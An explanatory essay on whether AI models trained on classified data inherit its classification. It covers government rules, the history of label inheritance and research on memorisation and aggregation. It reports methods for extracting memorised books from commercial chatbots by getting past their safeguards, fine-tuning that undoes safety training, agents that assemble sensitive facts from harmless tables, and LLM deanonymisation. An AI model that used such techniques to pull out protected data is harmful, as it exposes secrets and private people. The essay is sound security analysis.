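Australia's government security manual has added many rules for AI, but none of those listed in the Australian Signals Directorate's *Information security manual December 2025 changes* (2025) sets the classification of a trained model. The new controls recommend documenting each model, verifying the source and integrity of its weights and training data, and limiting how many queries it answers. They also recommend hiding exact confidence scores from users, which would help conceal the launcher detector's failure cases.

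The manual does vary other measures by classification. For example, the minimum passphrase is 17 characters on a SECRET system and 20 on a TOP SECRET one. Later editions have kept adding AI controls, including one that involves deleting conversational data, according to *From Securing AI to using AI for Cyber Defence*, an IDM article on the June 2026 edition.

### Which uses of secret data count

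The British, French and American intelligence texts use different words for the contact with secret data that brings the rule into play.

| Source | Kind of contact | Result | Force |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ministry of Defence | Model "developed using" classified data | At least the data's classification | Compulsory |
| ANSSI | Data "used to design and train" the model | The same sensitivity as the data | Mostly advice |
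| ODNI | Data to which the AI "has been exposed" | A finding on what the AI could reveal, and an official's decision on its level | Compulsory |

The wording matters when engineers train a model on public data but test it on secret data. Suppose they train five versions of the launcher detector on press photographs, run each on 200 Secret satellite images and keep the best. The Secret images affect only which version is kept, not the weights of any version. That choice can carry at most log₂ 5, or about 2.3, bits of information. A bit is the answer to one yes-or-no question, and a satellite image takes millions of bits to store.

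On a plain reading, the engineers still *developed* the model using Secret data, so the British rule would make its weights SECRET. Paragraph 168 of the ministry's directive does not distinguish training data from test data, though the directive does so elsewhere. ANSSI's term "design" could also cover choosing a version of the model. Under ICD 505, the model has arguably been exposed to the images, but the chief AI officer could easily find that 2.3 bits are not enough to recreate any of them. An official could then consider whether to classify the weights on other grounds, such as what they reveal about American capabilities. The test results would need their own classification under any of these rules.

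The term "exposed" also covers more than training. A language model that reads a Secret report to answer a question has been exposed to it, although its weights have not changed. The report may remain in a log or a retrieval store, so a chief AI officer would have to review the whole system, not just the weights file.

### The high-water mark

The inheritance rule is much older than modern AI. In 1969 Clark Weissman of the System Development Corporation, an American defence contractor, described ADEPT-50, a computer system that let several people share one mainframe while working with files of different secrecy. The system kept a label for each job. The label rose when the job opened a more secret file, and it gained any new categories that the file belonged to. Each new file took the label of the job at the time the job created it. Weissman called this a high-water mark.

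Later researchers made the idea stricter and more general. In 1973 David Bell and Leonard LaPadula, at the research organisation MITRE, set out a model of secure computing in which a program reading Secret data may not write to a less secret file. In 1976 the computer scientist Dorothy Denning described security labels as a lattice, a mathematical structure in which any two labels have a lowest label that covers both. Information computed from two sources takes that label.

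Applied to a model *M* trained on *n* items, the rule has two parts. Let *ℓᵢ* be the classification level of item *i*, and *Cᵢ* the set of compartments it belongs to. Then:

*level*(*M*) ≥ max(*ℓ*₁, *ℓ*₂, …, *ℓₙ*)

*compartments*(*M*) ⊇ *C*₁ ∪ *C*₂ ∪ … ∪ *Cₙ*

A model trained on classified data is classified at least as high as the most highly classified item in that data, and it belongs to every compartment that any item belongs to. An unclassified base model doesn't raise the level or add compartments. An official may still decide that the combination of items deserves more protection than the individual items, and set a higher level or add compartments. A person may use the model only with a clearance at the model's level or above, admission to all of its compartments and a need-to-know.

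Weissman's system raised the label because it did not track which parts of a file had ended up in the result. The same reasoning fits training well, since nobody can trace particular weights to particular images. The method also has an old weakness that computer scientists call label creep, in which labels rise easily and never fall on their own. A job on ADEPT-50 that opened a Top Secret file and used nothing from it would still make its next new file Top Secret. Likewise, one Top Secret image among 5,000 Secret ones makes the launcher detector Top Secret.

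### One model, two compartments

Suppose the detector's first 5,000 training images are Secret and belong to compartment A, which protects a particular satellite. The engineers then add 50 Secret photographs that agents took near missile bases. These belong to compartment B, which protects the agents. Sixty analysts have access to A and twenty to B, and eight of them have access to both.

| Model | Level | Compartments | Analysts who may use it |
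|---|---|---|---|
| Trained on the satellite images | Secret | A | 60 |
| Trained on the agents' photographs | Secret | B | 20 |
| Trained on both | Secret | A and B | 8 |

The classification level is the same, but 52 of the 60 analysts who could use the satellite model are not allowed to use the combined one. The agents' photographs make up only about one per cent of the training data, but the formula does not account for proportions. An analyst who drew the boxes on half of the satellite images could lose access to the model they helped to train.

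Not all the published rules produce this result as clearly as the formula does. Britain's paragraph 168 refers to classification but not codewords. Read literally, it makes the combined model SECRET and leaves the originator to carry over the codewords. ICD 505 covers such restrictions, at least for outputs, by requiring the "most restrictive control markings". But neither A nor B is more restrictive than the other. They keep out different people, so a model that could reveal both sets of images needs both markings to protect them.

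ANSSI warns that, because of the way neural networks are built, an organisation cannot manage each user's access rights to the training data inside a model. It therefore strongly recommends training a model only on data that its users are allowed to see, and deciding before the project starts which data to train on and which to keep in a store that can check access rights.

The engineers could train the detector on the satellite images alone and put the agents' photographs in a database that only people admitted to B can open. All 60 analysts would keep the model, but it would learn nothing from the photographs. If the photographs improve detection enough to be worth the extra work, the engineers could instead make two add-on files for the same public base model. One, trained on the satellite images, would go to the 60 analysts, and the other, trained on both sets, would go to the eight.

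## How much of the training data can be recovered from a model?

The inheritance rule assumes that a model may still contain the data it learned from. Researchers have tested this on novels, web pages, photographs of faces and public satellite images, because they can publish the results and compare what they recover with the originals. They have recovered whole books from some large language models. They have mostly recovered rough likenesses, and clues about which images were used in training, from image classifiers, which are more similar to the launcher detector.

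### Four kinds of leak

An adversary can try to learn four things from a model. Verbatim recovery means getting a training item back word for word or pixel for pixel. Membership inference means telling whether a particular item was in the training data. Model inversion means reconstructing a typical input, such as an image that the model strongly recognises as a launcher or as a certain person's face. Property inference means working out a fact about the dataset as a whole, such as how much of it came from one region. *Securing AI Systems* (2025), a guide to known attacks, gives similar definitions of the last three.

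| Leak | What the adversary needs | What it could reveal about the launcher detector |
|---|---|---|
| Verbatim recovery | The model, and often part of the item | A Secret image, including how sharp it is and what it shows |
| Membership inference | A copy of the image, and similar images for comparison | That the ministry had this image and trained on it |
| Reconstruction | The model, and ordinary pictures of similar things | Roughly how a launcher looks to the satellite |
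| Property inference | The model, and usually comparison models trained on known data | Which terrain, seasons or launcher types dominate the training set |

Membership inference, which tests whether a particular image was in the training data, is of limited use against secret images because the adversary needs the image to run the test. A spy who has stolen a Secret image already knows most of what it reveals. The risk is greater if the ministry also trained the detector on pictures from a commercial satellite company. An adversary could buy the same pictures and test each one, and any match would point to a place that the ministry's analysts had studied.

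### Whole books from language models

Courts want to know whether AI companies' models contain copies of copyrighted books, so much of the best evidence on verbatim recovery comes from novels. In *Extracting memorized pieces of (copyrighted) books from open-weight language models*, Cooper, Lemley and colleagues (2025) tested 14 models whose weights anyone can download on 200 books. They gave each model the first 50 tokens (words or parts of words) of 100-token passages and calculated the probability that it would continue with exactly the next 50. They counted a passage as memorised if that probability was at least 0.1 per cent.

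Most of the models had memorised little of most books. Meta's Llama 3.1 70B, which has 70 billion parameters (weights), had memorised about 0.6 per cent of passages drawn at random from a collection of nearly 200,000 books. But it had memorised almost all of *1984* and the first Harry Potter novel. It would reproduce passages covering 43 per cent of the Harry Potter text at least half the time. Given only the first few words of the first chapter, it produced a nearly perfect copy of the book. The same test found less than 0.4 per cent of *Sandman Slim*, a less famous novel. A security official who relied on the 0.6 per cent average could therefore release a model that contained a complete secret report.

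Reproducing a text exactly does not prove that a model memorised it. *Extractable Memorization From First Principles* (2026) demonstrates that a capable model will repeat almost any text a user gives it, including text it never saw in training. Researchers therefore need to run the same test on text the model cannot have seen. Cooper and colleagues did this with books published after Llama's training had ended. Apart from the copyright notice and some popular quotations, every passage in one 2025 novel had less than a ten-trillionth of one per cent chance of being reproduced.

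Commercial chatbots have safeguards against reciting books, but these do not always work. In August and September 2025, Ahmed, Cooper and colleagues (2026), in *Extracting books from production language models*, tried to recover 13 books from four commercial models, counting only nearly exact passages of at least 100 words. They recovered 95.8 per cent of the first Harry Potter novel from Claude 3.7 Sonnet, 76.8 per cent from Gemini 2.5 Pro and 70.3 per cent from Grok 3. They recovered 4 per cent from GPT-4.1, which refused to continue after the first chapter. They had to get around the safeguards of Claude and GPT-4.1, but Gemini and Grok complied without this step. The Gemini run cost $2.44 and the Claude run about $120.

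Most of their other attempts on copyrighted books recovered 10 per cent or less, and they had chosen books that Llama was known to have memorised. They also used different settings for each model, so the percentages cannot be compared between companies. All four models are now more than a year old. The results still prove that a model behind a company's safeguards can contain an almost complete book.

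Safety training can hide memorised text without removing it. *Alignment Whack-a-Mole* (Liu, Mireshghallah and colleagues, 2026) tested how much of 81 copyrighted books GPT-4o, Gemini 2.5 Pro and DeepSeek-V3.1 could reproduce. Before fine-tuning, GPT-4o reproduced about 7 per cent of a book on average, in runs of no more than 26 words. After the models were fine-tuned on other books, they reproduced up to 85–90 per cent of some of the test books. Fine-tuning on machine-written stories had little effect, which suggests that the text was already in the weights and that training on real novels made it accessible again. The pattern was the same in Llama 3.1 405B, which Meta publishes both before and after chatbot training. The model readily reproduced books before that training and hardly did so afterwards, but fine-tuning brought most of the text back.

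The researchers' percentages are generous because they count any run of five or more matching words. When the researchers fine-tuned models on one author and tested them on others, about three quarters of the matching words were in runs of only five to nine. But GPT-4o reproduced 69 per cent of the children's novel *Coraline* in runs of more than 50 words.

These experiments bear directly on the finding that American intelligence agencies must make about what an AI could reveal. Ordinary questions to GPT-4o would have turned up only short fragments of training data. An adversary with stolen weights can fine-tune them, so an agency would have to fine-tune the model too before making its finding.

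Unlike the researchers, adversaries also have no original to check the output against. When Ahmed and colleagues prompted GPT-4.1 to continue *A Game of Thrones*, it produced scenes that resembled the book but did not match it. A foreign intelligence service might get an equally convincing report about a missile base and not know whether it came from the training data or was made up. The service could easily check the report if the base belonged to its own country.

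### Was this item in the training data?

Membership inference works because models usually make smaller errors on items they trained on. To judge whether an error is small enough to suggest that a model trained on an item, researchers train comparison models, some with the item and some without it. Hayes, Shumailov and colleagues (2025), in *Strong Membership Inference Attacks on Massive Datasets and (Moderately) Large Language Models*, trained more than 4,000 comparison models, with 10 million to 1 billion parameters. The datasets they used were up to a thousand times larger than those in earlier studies.

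The test's score is how often it ranked a random training text above a random text from outside the training set. A score of 0.5 is no better than guessing, and 1 is perfect. The score stayed below 0.7 under normal training conditions, in which the model trains on each text once. Repeated passes through the data raised it. For one model with 140 million parameters, it rose from 0.57 after one pass to 0.80 after ten.

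An attacker may be able to tell that a text was in a model's training data without being able to extract the text. Hayes and colleagues took the 1,000 texts that their test most confidently placed in the training set and found that 713 were there, compared with about 500 expected from guessing. Extracting any of the 713 was impractical, because even the easiest would have taken about 230,000 attempts for a 90 per cent chance of success. An agency that tests a model only for verbatim recovery could therefore miss a leak of which texts were in the training data.

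Morris, Sitawarin and colleagues (2025) found in *How much do language models memorize?* that membership inference becomes harder as the training set grows. They trained a model with 1.5 billion parameters on about 19 million short texts and could identify which texts were in the training set with a score of 0.96, on a scale where 0.5 means guessing. With nine times as many texts, the score fell to 0.55. They predict that the test fails for an average item in most modern language models, which train on trillions of words. A ministry's own fine-tuning set is usually far smaller, so this prediction is little evidence that its texts can't be identified.

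The closest public match to the launcher detector is a study of fine-tuned image classifiers. Tobaben, Ito and colleagues (2024), in *Impact of Dataset Properties on Membership Inference Vulnerability of Deep Transfer Learning*, started with a public image model and trained a new final layer on various datasets, including two made up of satellite and aerial pictures. They measured the share of training images that the test correctly identified and subtracted the share of other images that it wrongly flagged. This difference, the adversary's advantage, shrank as the number of training images per class, *S*, grew:

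advantage ≈ *k* / *S*^β

Here *k* is a constant that depends on the dataset. For the average image, β was about 0.5, so quadrupling the number of images halves the adversary's advantage. For the most exposed image in a set of medical pictures, β was only about 0.27, so halving the advantage takes roughly 13 times as many images.

The researchers then estimated how many images it would take to reduce the adversary's advantage to the level a formal privacy guarantee would allow. The average image required about 19,000 images per class, at a strict setting where the test wrongly flags one in a thousand images from outside the training data. The most exposed image required about 7 million, even at a looser setting of one in ten. The launcher detector has about 5,000 images. An adversary would probably find it hard to single out a typical picture of a launcher on a road, but might be able to single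 out the only picture of a new prototype.

Some conditions of the study favour the adversary, who knows what kind of data the ministry used and can train 256 comparison models on similar images. Few countries could do that for images from a secret satellite. But the researchers mostly retrained a single layer, and a detector trained entirely from scratch on Secret images would probably leak more.

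### Rebuilding images from a classifier

A classifier outputs a handful of scores, so it can't output a training image the way a language model can output the text of a book. Researchers have to reconstruct the images from the weights or the scores. Oz, Yehudai and colleagues did this for classifiers built on large public vision models, which earlier methods could not do, in *Reconstructing Training Data From Real-World Models Trained with Transfer Learning* (2024). *Securing Transfer-Learned Networks with Reverse Homomorphic Encryption* (2025) includes recognisable reconstructions from classifiers fine-tuned on 10 or 40 images, though one of its tests with 40 images also produced many false matches. These sets are much smaller than the detector's 5,000 images, but some military tasks have no more than a few dozen examples.

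Reported success rates for model inversion, which reconstructs training data from a model, depend heavily on how the results are judged. Researchers usually attack a face classifier in which each class is one person, then use a second classifier to check whether the reconstructed face belongs to that person. Ho, Koh and colleagues (2025) suspected that the second classifier was making the same mistakes as the first. In *Revisiting Model Inversion Evaluation*, they rejudged 27 set-ups with a general-purpose AI model that compared each reconstruction with real photographs of the person. Under this test, one attack's success rate fell from 91 to 28 per cent, and no attack reached 80 per cent.

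Smith, Torp and Breuer (2026), in *Adaptive Model Inversion Attacks Generalize a Privacy-Robustness Tradeoff*, found that standard tests can also understate leakage. With simple changes to the attacks, face classifiers leaked 1.16 to 6.59 times as much as those tests had suggested. The largest increases were in models whose defences had been reported to give the strongest privacy. The two findings are compatible, since the usual judge can overstate what an attack recovers while the usual attack is too weak, and an official who has only one reported score cannot tell which error is larger.

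Faces are also an unusually bad case. Each class in a face classifier covers one person, so a typical image of the class reveals private information about that person. The detector's launcher class covers thousands of pictures of many vehicles, so a typical image would show a generic launcher from above. It might reveal something about the satellite's viewing angle or resolution, but not where any particular launcher was.

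The adversary's own pictures also matter, because these methods use them as a guide to what a realistic image looks like. In one of the set-ups that Ho and colleagues reassessed, 34 per cent of reconstructions succeeded when the attack used ordinary photographs of faces, and under 2 per cent when it used faces from works of art. A country with good satellites of its own would have a better starting point than one with only press photographs.

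A failed reconstruction can still leak facts about the dataset. *On Reconstructing Training Data From Bayesian Posteriors and Trained Models* (2025) gives the example of a classifier trained on cats and dogs. An adversary that reconstructs cats and dogs matching none of the training pictures has still learned what those pictures showed. For the launcher detector, the adversary might not need reconstructions, because it could run the model on pictures of its own launchers in different places. If the detector did well in desert and badly in snow, the ministry probably had few images from the north.

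### What raises memorisation

Repetition has the clearest effect. For *How Much Can a LoRA Adapter Memorize?*, Tan, Du and Feng (2026) hid random eight-digit numbers in the training data for a LoRA adapter, an add-on file of weights, and measured how much of each number's roughly 26 bits of information the adapter stored. After three passes through the data, it had stored 4.5 bits of a number that appeared once, 19 bits of one that appeared four times and 24 bits of one that appeared 16 times. In an intelligence archive, the same coordinates or code name may appear in dozens of reports, even if each report is in the training set only once.

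*On the Effectiveness of Membership Inference in Targeted Data Extraction* (2025) summarises earlier work by Nicholas Carlini and colleagues, which found that memorisation rises with model size, repetition and the amount of surrounding text that the tester supplies. Cooper and colleagues compared Llama 3.1 models with 8 billion and 70 billion parameters and also found that the larger model memorised more, though not for every book. The effect of model size on membership inference is less regular when engineers enlarge the dataset along with the model. In tests by Hayes and colleagues, a model with 85 million parameters leaked more than one with a billion.

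The most completely recovered books are famous ones, which probably appeared many times in the training data, in whole or in part. But rare texts are easier to detect by membership inference, because a model that wasn't trained on them would predict them badly. Hayes and colleagues found that long texts and texts with unusual words were easier to identify as training data. A secret report can be exposed through both recovery and membership inference if it describes something unusual and much of it recurs in later reports.

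Fine-tuning on a small set can combine several of these risks, as engineers often go through the data many times. Fine-tuning also comes last, and models partly forget data used early in training. Yet an image classifier that starts from a good public model has less to learn from the secret images than one trained from scratch, so it has less need to memorise them.

The training method also affects how much information a model stores. Tan and colleagues compared ordinary fine-tuning, in which a model learns to reproduce the right answers, with a form of reinforcement learning, in which it tries out answers and is rewarded for correct ones. With ordinary fine-tuning, the model stored 60 per cent of the information in the eight-digit numbers. With reinforcement learning, it stored none, because it almost never guessed a number correctly and so was almost never rewarded. It did store some information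 about answers it could already produce.

### How much could the weights hold?

Morris and colleagues estimated that language models of the GPT type can store about 3.6 bits per parameter. They measured this by training models on random strings. One random string gives no help in predicting another, so anything that a model can predict about a string must come from memory. Each string had 64 tokens, drawn from 2,048 possibilities. One token therefore carries log₂ 2,048 = 11 bits, and the whole string carries 704. If the trained model assigns string *x* the probability *p*(*x*), a compression program can use the model to shorten the string to −log₂ *p*(*x*) bits. The difference is what the model has stored:

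stored bits = 704 + log₂ *p*(*x*)

If the program can shorten a 704-bit string to 204 bits, for example, the model has stored 500 bits about it. The researchers added up the stored bits for all the strings, and repeated this with larger datasets until the total stopped rising.

The estimate of 3.6 bits per weight holds up fairly well for similar models. Morris and colleagues got an average of 3.5 bits when they stored each weight at the usual lower precision and 3.8 at double that precision. Tan and colleagues later got just under 4 bits when they fine-tuned all the weights of a small language model. *Incompressible Knowledge Probes* (2026) puts the range from earlier work at 2 to 4 bits. But *How Large Must a Model Be to Grok?* (2026) reports only about 0.8 bits for a different family of models, so the 3.6 figure does not apply to every model. Morris and colleagues also tested capacity only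 on models with at most 20 million parameters, and larger ones may differ.

For a model with 7 billion parameters, the sum is:

7,000,000,000 × 3.6 bits = 25.2 billion bits ≈ 3.15 gigabytes

At 3,000 characters a page, that is about a million pages of plain text, and more if the model stores the text in compressed form. At 0.8 bits per parameter, it would be 0.7 gigabytes, or more than 200,000 pages. Either amount could hold a large archive of reports. This calculation does not show that the model has stored any report, and the model also uses its weights for grammar, general knowledge and the patterns that reports share.

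The capacity figure is more reassuring for base models than for fine-tuned ones. Morris and colleagues mention a model with 8 billion parameters that trained on about 7 terabytes of text. By their estimate it can store 3.6 gigabytes, so it can't have kept most of that text. A ministry that fine-tunes the same model on 100,000 five-page reports adds only 1.5 gigabytes of text, which is less than the model's estimated capacity. If the engineers train a small add-on file instead, it can store less, but Tan and colleagues calculate that a typical add-on for a 7-billion-parameter model can hold at least 10 megabytes, or more than 3,000 pages.

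The launcher detector has 25 million weights and could hold about 11 megabytes at 3.6 bits per weight, if that figure applies to image models, which is uncertain. If each compressed satellite image takes up 5 million bits, the weights could store 18 of the 5,000 images in full, with no capacity left for recognising launchers. The detector can't contain a copy of the whole archive, but it could retain a few unusual images or faint traces of many.

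Short secrets, however, take little space to store. About 49 bits are enough to identify any square metre of the Earth's surface, so a language model trained on reports could store the coordinates of every site in them using a negligible share of its capacity.

### Is the inheritance rule too broad?

Supporters of the rule can argue that nobody can certify that a given secret is absent from a model, because a failed attempt to recover it shows only that one method failed. GPT-4o appeared to have memorised little until Liu and colleagues fine-tuned it, and the image defences with the best reported privacy had some of the largest hidden leaks. A ministry also can't recall weights once an adversary has copied them, so any recovery method invented in the next five years can be used on the stolen copy.

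Critics can reply that this standard would prevent the release of any model, however little it had learned. If an analyst spends ten years studying Secret images and then writes a manual on how to tell a truck from a bus, officials classify the manual by its contents, not by what the analyst has seen. The supporters' argument also treats doubt as a reason for secrecy, while the American order does the opposite. Supporters might answer that an official can read the manual before releasing it but can't read the weights. That difference is real, but it is a reason to test models as well as to classify them.

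The case for the rule is strongest for large language models fine-tuned on the text of secret reports. These models have ample capacity to store the text, they can output whole documents, and researchers have recovered entire books from similar models. The case is also strong for any model fine-tuned on a few dozen images, and probably for image generators, since researchers extracted training images from one type as early as 2023. An agency would need very good evidence before assuming that the secrets were gone from any of these models.

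The critics' argument applies to small classifiers trained on thousands of similar images, especially if the engineers started from a public model and changed few of its weights. The remaining risk comes mainly from unusual images, which the engineers can look for and leave out. A language model trained only by reinforcement learning falls in between. It may store few facts it could not already produce, but the evidence for this comes from small experiments with artificial secrets.

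A cloud detector trained on the same 5,000 images would be a better test of whether the rule goes too far than the launcher detector. The launcher detector's weights may need to stay Secret for other reasons, even if they leak no images. Civilian weather services already have cloud detectors, and this one would help an adversary only if its design revealed something about the satellite. The British rule would still make it SECRET, but under the American intelligence directive, an official could classify it lower if tests found no trace of the images.

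## Can a model be classified higher than its training data?

A model can be classified higher than anything it was trained on. The inheritance rule sets only a minimum, and officials can choose a higher level when a compilation of harmless or less secret items reveals something that no single item does. In principle, a model trained entirely on unclassified documents could be classified Secret.

### The American test for compilations

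Section 1.7(e) of the White House order lets officials classify a compilation of individually unclassified items if together they reveal an additional association or relationship. That link must meet the order's normal standards for classification, and the individual items must not already reveal it. A NASA regulation, *§ 1203.302*, repeats the test and describes a compilation as an aggregate of "pre-existing" unclassified items.

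Suppose the US Army trains a language model on public material about its helicopters. A maintenance manual gives the number of flying hours after which a gearbox needs an overhaul, and only one depot can do this work. The depot's schedule shows that its bays are full from 3 to 15 May. Soldiers' families have posted that one squadron has flown every night since January and is holding a leaving party on 1 May. When a user asks where the squadron will be, the model answers that the squadron's helicopters will be at the depot in the first half of May.

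This answer links a unit, a place and a date, and concerns military operations, one of the order's eight subjects. An official could describe the damage, since an enemy could attack the depot or act elsewhere while the squadron was grounded. The manual and the schedule do not name the squadron, and the posts do not name the depot, so no single item reveals the link. The answer therefore seems to pass the test. It would fail if the training data included a local newspaper article that gave the squadron's travel dates.

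The US government must also own or control the information, or have had it produced. The Army's model meets this condition. If a private company trained an identical model on the same public documents for its own purposes, officials could not classify its answers under the order, however accurate they were.

The official would have to consider the answer and the weights separately. The answer loses its value on 16 May, but the weights could produce similar answers about other squadrons for years. It is also doubtful whether weights are a compilation, because they are new numbers rather than a collection of existing items. The official could avoid that argument by treating the model as a new military capability and classifying it under the general procedure, but would still have to describe the damage that disclosing it would do.

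### From Secret to Top Secret

Section 1.7(e) applies only to items that are individually unclassified, so an American official who wants to raise a model from Secret to Top Secret has to rely on the general scale of damage. Each training image for the launcher detector shows one place on one day, but 5,000 of them might show which regions the satellite rarely photographs. If an adversary could recover that pattern from the weights, the general scale might justify Top Secret, and so might Britain's rule on aggregation.

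Quist (1991), a classification officer at a US nuclear site in Oak Ridge, Tennessee, tried to quantify when a collection should be classified higher than its items. In *Classification of Compilations of Information*, he assigned a damage value of 1 to the release of a Confidential item, 100 to a Secret one and 10,000 to a Top Secret one. On this scale, releasing a hundred different Confidential items would do as much damage as releasing one Secret item, so the collection should be Secret.

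Quist thought this was sound in theory but advised against using it. A reader cleared only for Confidential material could break the rules by opening two Confidential reports, one with 60 items and the other with 50, because their combined contents would be classified above Confidential. The method would also push most military models to the top of the scale. If each of the detector's 5,000 Secret images revealed something different, their combined score would be 500,000, or 50 times the threshold for Top Secret. That score would measure the damage from losing the images, but the weights might reveal far less.

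### The Pentagon's concern about speed

In February 2024 Captain Lugo of Task Force Lima could not officially say whether language models were revealing secrets by combining unclassified data. But DefenseScoop reported that he could theorise "pretty confidently" that they might, because people had been able to do this before generative AI. He thought language models made the problem worse because they were fast and had access to vast amounts of information.

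The clues Lugo had in mind were already public, so classifying the Pentagon's own models would not stop an adversary from giving those clues to a different model. He was less worried about users getting data out of Pentagon systems.

### Aggregation and inference in databases

Computer scientists studied the same problem in databases that held information at several classification levels. In the mid-1990s, Ashby, Jajodia and colleagues surveyed this research for the US National Computer Security Center in *NCSC Technical Report 005*. They distinguished inference, in which a user deduces more secret information from less secret data, from aggregation, in which a collection is officially classified higher than its individual items.

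Aggregation can raise classification by revealing a link between different things or through quantity alone. A list of companies and a list of government agencies may both be unclassified, while the fact that one of the companies works for one of the agencies is secret. The threshold for quantity is harder to define. Quist cites a hypothetical case in which the location of one missile silo is unclassified but the locations of all 500 are classified, and asks how the locations of 23 or 499 silos should be classified.

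Database designers could protect a link by storing it separately under a higher label. Users with a low clearance could then look up companies and agencies without seeing which belonged together. Enforcing limits on how much a user could retrieve was still a research problem, according to Ashby and colleagues. A user could get around a limit by requesting ten silos a day, or several users could pool their results.

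Many researchers made the problem manageable with a "closed-world assumption" that both the clues and the secret were in the database. Ashby and colleagues warned that real adversaries also use common sense and specialist knowledge. Missing data can be a clue too. If the families of one squadron all stop posting on the same day, an observer could infer that the squadron is about to leave.

The distinction between links and quantity is still useful for AI models. The squadron's location is a link, so an official can state exactly what needs protection. Engineers usually protect a link in a database by putting it in a separate table, but they can't do this with a model's weights. The closed-world assumption also fails for language models, because they learn a great deal about the world before an agency fine-tunes them.

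AI agents that look things up in separate databases are closer to the older problem, in which harmless pieces of information become sensitive when combined. *The Sum Leaks More Than Its Parts* (Patil, Stengel-Eskin and Bansal, 2025) tested this in 119 scenarios. Several AI agents each held one harmless table, such as customer names or purchases. Another agent questioned them and tried to combine their answers into something sensitive, such as a named customer's worry about heart disease. It succeeded in more than 60 per cent of the sensitive cases when the agents holding the tables had only basic defences. This is close to a worst case, because the questioning agent was given a correct plan.

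When the agents considered what the questioner might be trying to learn before answering, they blocked 89 to 97 per cent of sensitive questions. But they succeeded on only 53 to 62 per cent of harmless tasks, down from at least 64 per cent with the basic defences. When the agents could share their records of the conversation and veto risky answers, they blocked 86 to 90 per cent of sensitive questions and succeeded on 66 to 70 per cent of harmless tasks.

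### Do models join facts they learned separately?

A model might have all the clues in its weights without being able to combine them. Treutlein, Choi and colleagues (2024), in *Connecting the Dots*, tested this by fine-tuning OpenAI's GPT-3.5 on distances between known cities and five unnamed ones labelled with random numbers. One training example gave the distance from "City 50337" to Sydney as 16,900 kilometres. Each known city was at least 2,000 kilometres from the unnamed city it was paired with, and the researchers added errors to the distances so that the model could not match them to memorised figures.

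The researchers trained ten versions of the model on about 5,000 examples for each unnamed city. One of these, City 50337, was Paris, but no training example identified it. When asked for a city's name, the models gave the right one 56 per cent of the time on average, without writing out any reasoning. They could also often pick the local food from a list that included dishes from neighbouring countries.

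In another experiment, the researchers trained each model on flips of a coin that landed heads either 70 or 80 per cent of the time. One flip reveals almost nothing, and a statistician would need at least 122 to tell the coins apart with 90 per cent confidence. The models often gave the wrong answer when asked directly, but the researchers could tell which coin 30 of the 32 models had been trained on from the probabilities they assigned to the possible answers.

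Treutlein and colleagues thought 2024 models were unlikely to do this in dangerous situations, where the hints would be more complex and mixed with irrelevant text. The training sets in their experiments contained little except hints. However, GPT-4 did better than GPT-3.5 on every task they gave to both, and current models are far more capable than either.

Models have more trouble combining two facts when both are new to them. In *Lessons from Studying Two-Hop Latent Reasoning*, Balesni, Korbak and Evans (2024) invented 693 sets of facts, each stating who a person is married to and the city where that spouse was born. They fine-tuned four models, including GPT-4o, on the separate facts and asked where a person's spouse was born. On 243 sets for which the models had never seen the combined question, the models knew each fact but did no better than chance when they had to answer immediately.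 They did well when they could write out their reasoning first.

The models could also answer immediately if both facts had appeared in the same training document, or if they had learned one of them in their original training. This helps explain the Paris result, since GPT-3.5 had already learned where the other cities were. It also makes the Army's helicopter model more worrying, because the base model may have already learned what the depot does, so fine-tuning might only need to supply the schedule.

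An agency that tests a fine-tuned model for this kind of leak should therefore let it reason in writing before it answers, and should test it on its full range of existing knowledge as well as the new documents. The mix of sources may also matter. *Out-of-Context Abduction* (2025) summarises earlier experiments in which models learned more from sources that the rest of their training data supported than from sources that it contradicted. So the Army's model might rely more on an official schedule than on rumours that had often proved wrong.

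### What an adversary can do with public tools

An adversary may not need to train a model. In *Large-scale online deanonymization with LLMs*, Lermen, Swanson and colleagues (2026) selected 338 users of the technology forum Hacker News who had linked to their own LinkedIn pages. They summarised each user's posts, removed names, usernames and links, and gave the result to an AI agent that could search the web. The agent correctly identified 226 people, or 67 per cent, and named the wrong person 25 times. Each search cost between $1 and $4.

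These people were easier to find than most anonymous users because they had not tried to hide. In a more realistic test on partly redacted interviews, the agent appeared to identify 9 of 33 scientists, though the researchers had to judge the matches themselves. According to Lermen and colleagues, the agents use the same clues as a skilled investigator and mainly make the work cheaper. Locating a squadron is a different task, but it also depends on linking details that seem harmless individually.

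High accuracy can also give a false impression of how much a model reveals. Al Ameen (2026), in *Reading Is Not Leaking*, wrote public records for 16 invented companies and had six systems, four of them language models, answer 128 questions about each company's private affairs. None of the systems ever got 56 of the questions right. Simply choosing the most common answer to each question would have been correct in 479 of 1,842 cases, and accounted for most of every system's score. Al Ameen separates the parts of the score as follows:

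accuracy = *L* × *R* + *G*

*L* is the share of questions that the public record can answer, and *R* is the share of those that the system gets right. *G* is the share of all questions that it gets right by luck.

Suppose the Army asks its model for the locations of 100 squadrons, and public clues exist for 20 of them. The model gets 15 of the 20 right, so *L* is 0.2 and *R* is 0.75. For the other 80 it always answers "at home base", which happens to be true for 60, so *G* is 0.6. The model's accuracy is 0.2 × 0.75 + 0.6 = 0.75. It worked out only 15 locations from the clues, so a score of 75 per cent might alarm an official more than it should.

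The adversary faces the same uncertainty. Even when the language models in Al Ameen's tests supported their answers with quotations, only 49 to 73 per cent of the scorable answers were correct. But an adversary could still use an unreliable answer to decide where to point a satellite.

### Can officials make secrets out of public facts?

Quist argued in 1991, when an earlier presidential order was in force, that officials should not classify a compilation of unclassified items unless the compiler had added something of substance. An adversary can legally collect the same items and combine them. Trying to protect information that obviously cannot be protected also makes people take the whole classification system less seriously.

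Quist thought that if a combination of items reveals a secret, officials had probably misclassified one of them. He compared this to cutting a secret photograph into jigsaw pieces. At least one piece has to stay secret, or anyone could put the picture back together. The Energy Department calls this the "keystone" principle. In the helicopter case, the Army would withhold the depot's schedule and leave the model unclassified.

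Vaguer wording may sometimes be enough. Al Ameen rewrote the source of each sensitive fact as a true but less precise statement. This hid every single-source fact from four language models and took 40 per cent less editing than deleting the sources would have. For example, the depot could announce that its bays were busy "in spring". Rewording works less well when several sources reveal the same fact, and the Army can't classify or rewrite the families' posts.

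Quist's general rule conflicts with the current order, because section 1.7(e) expressly allows officials to classify compilations. The order's supporters can argue that two harmless lists may become harmful when someone matches them, so the total harm can't be found by adding up the damage from each item. Quist partly agreed, accepting that officials could classify an association between two facts. He objected mainly to classifying a collection that added no new information. The squadron's link to the depot is an association, so Quist and the order's supporters disagree less than they first appear to.

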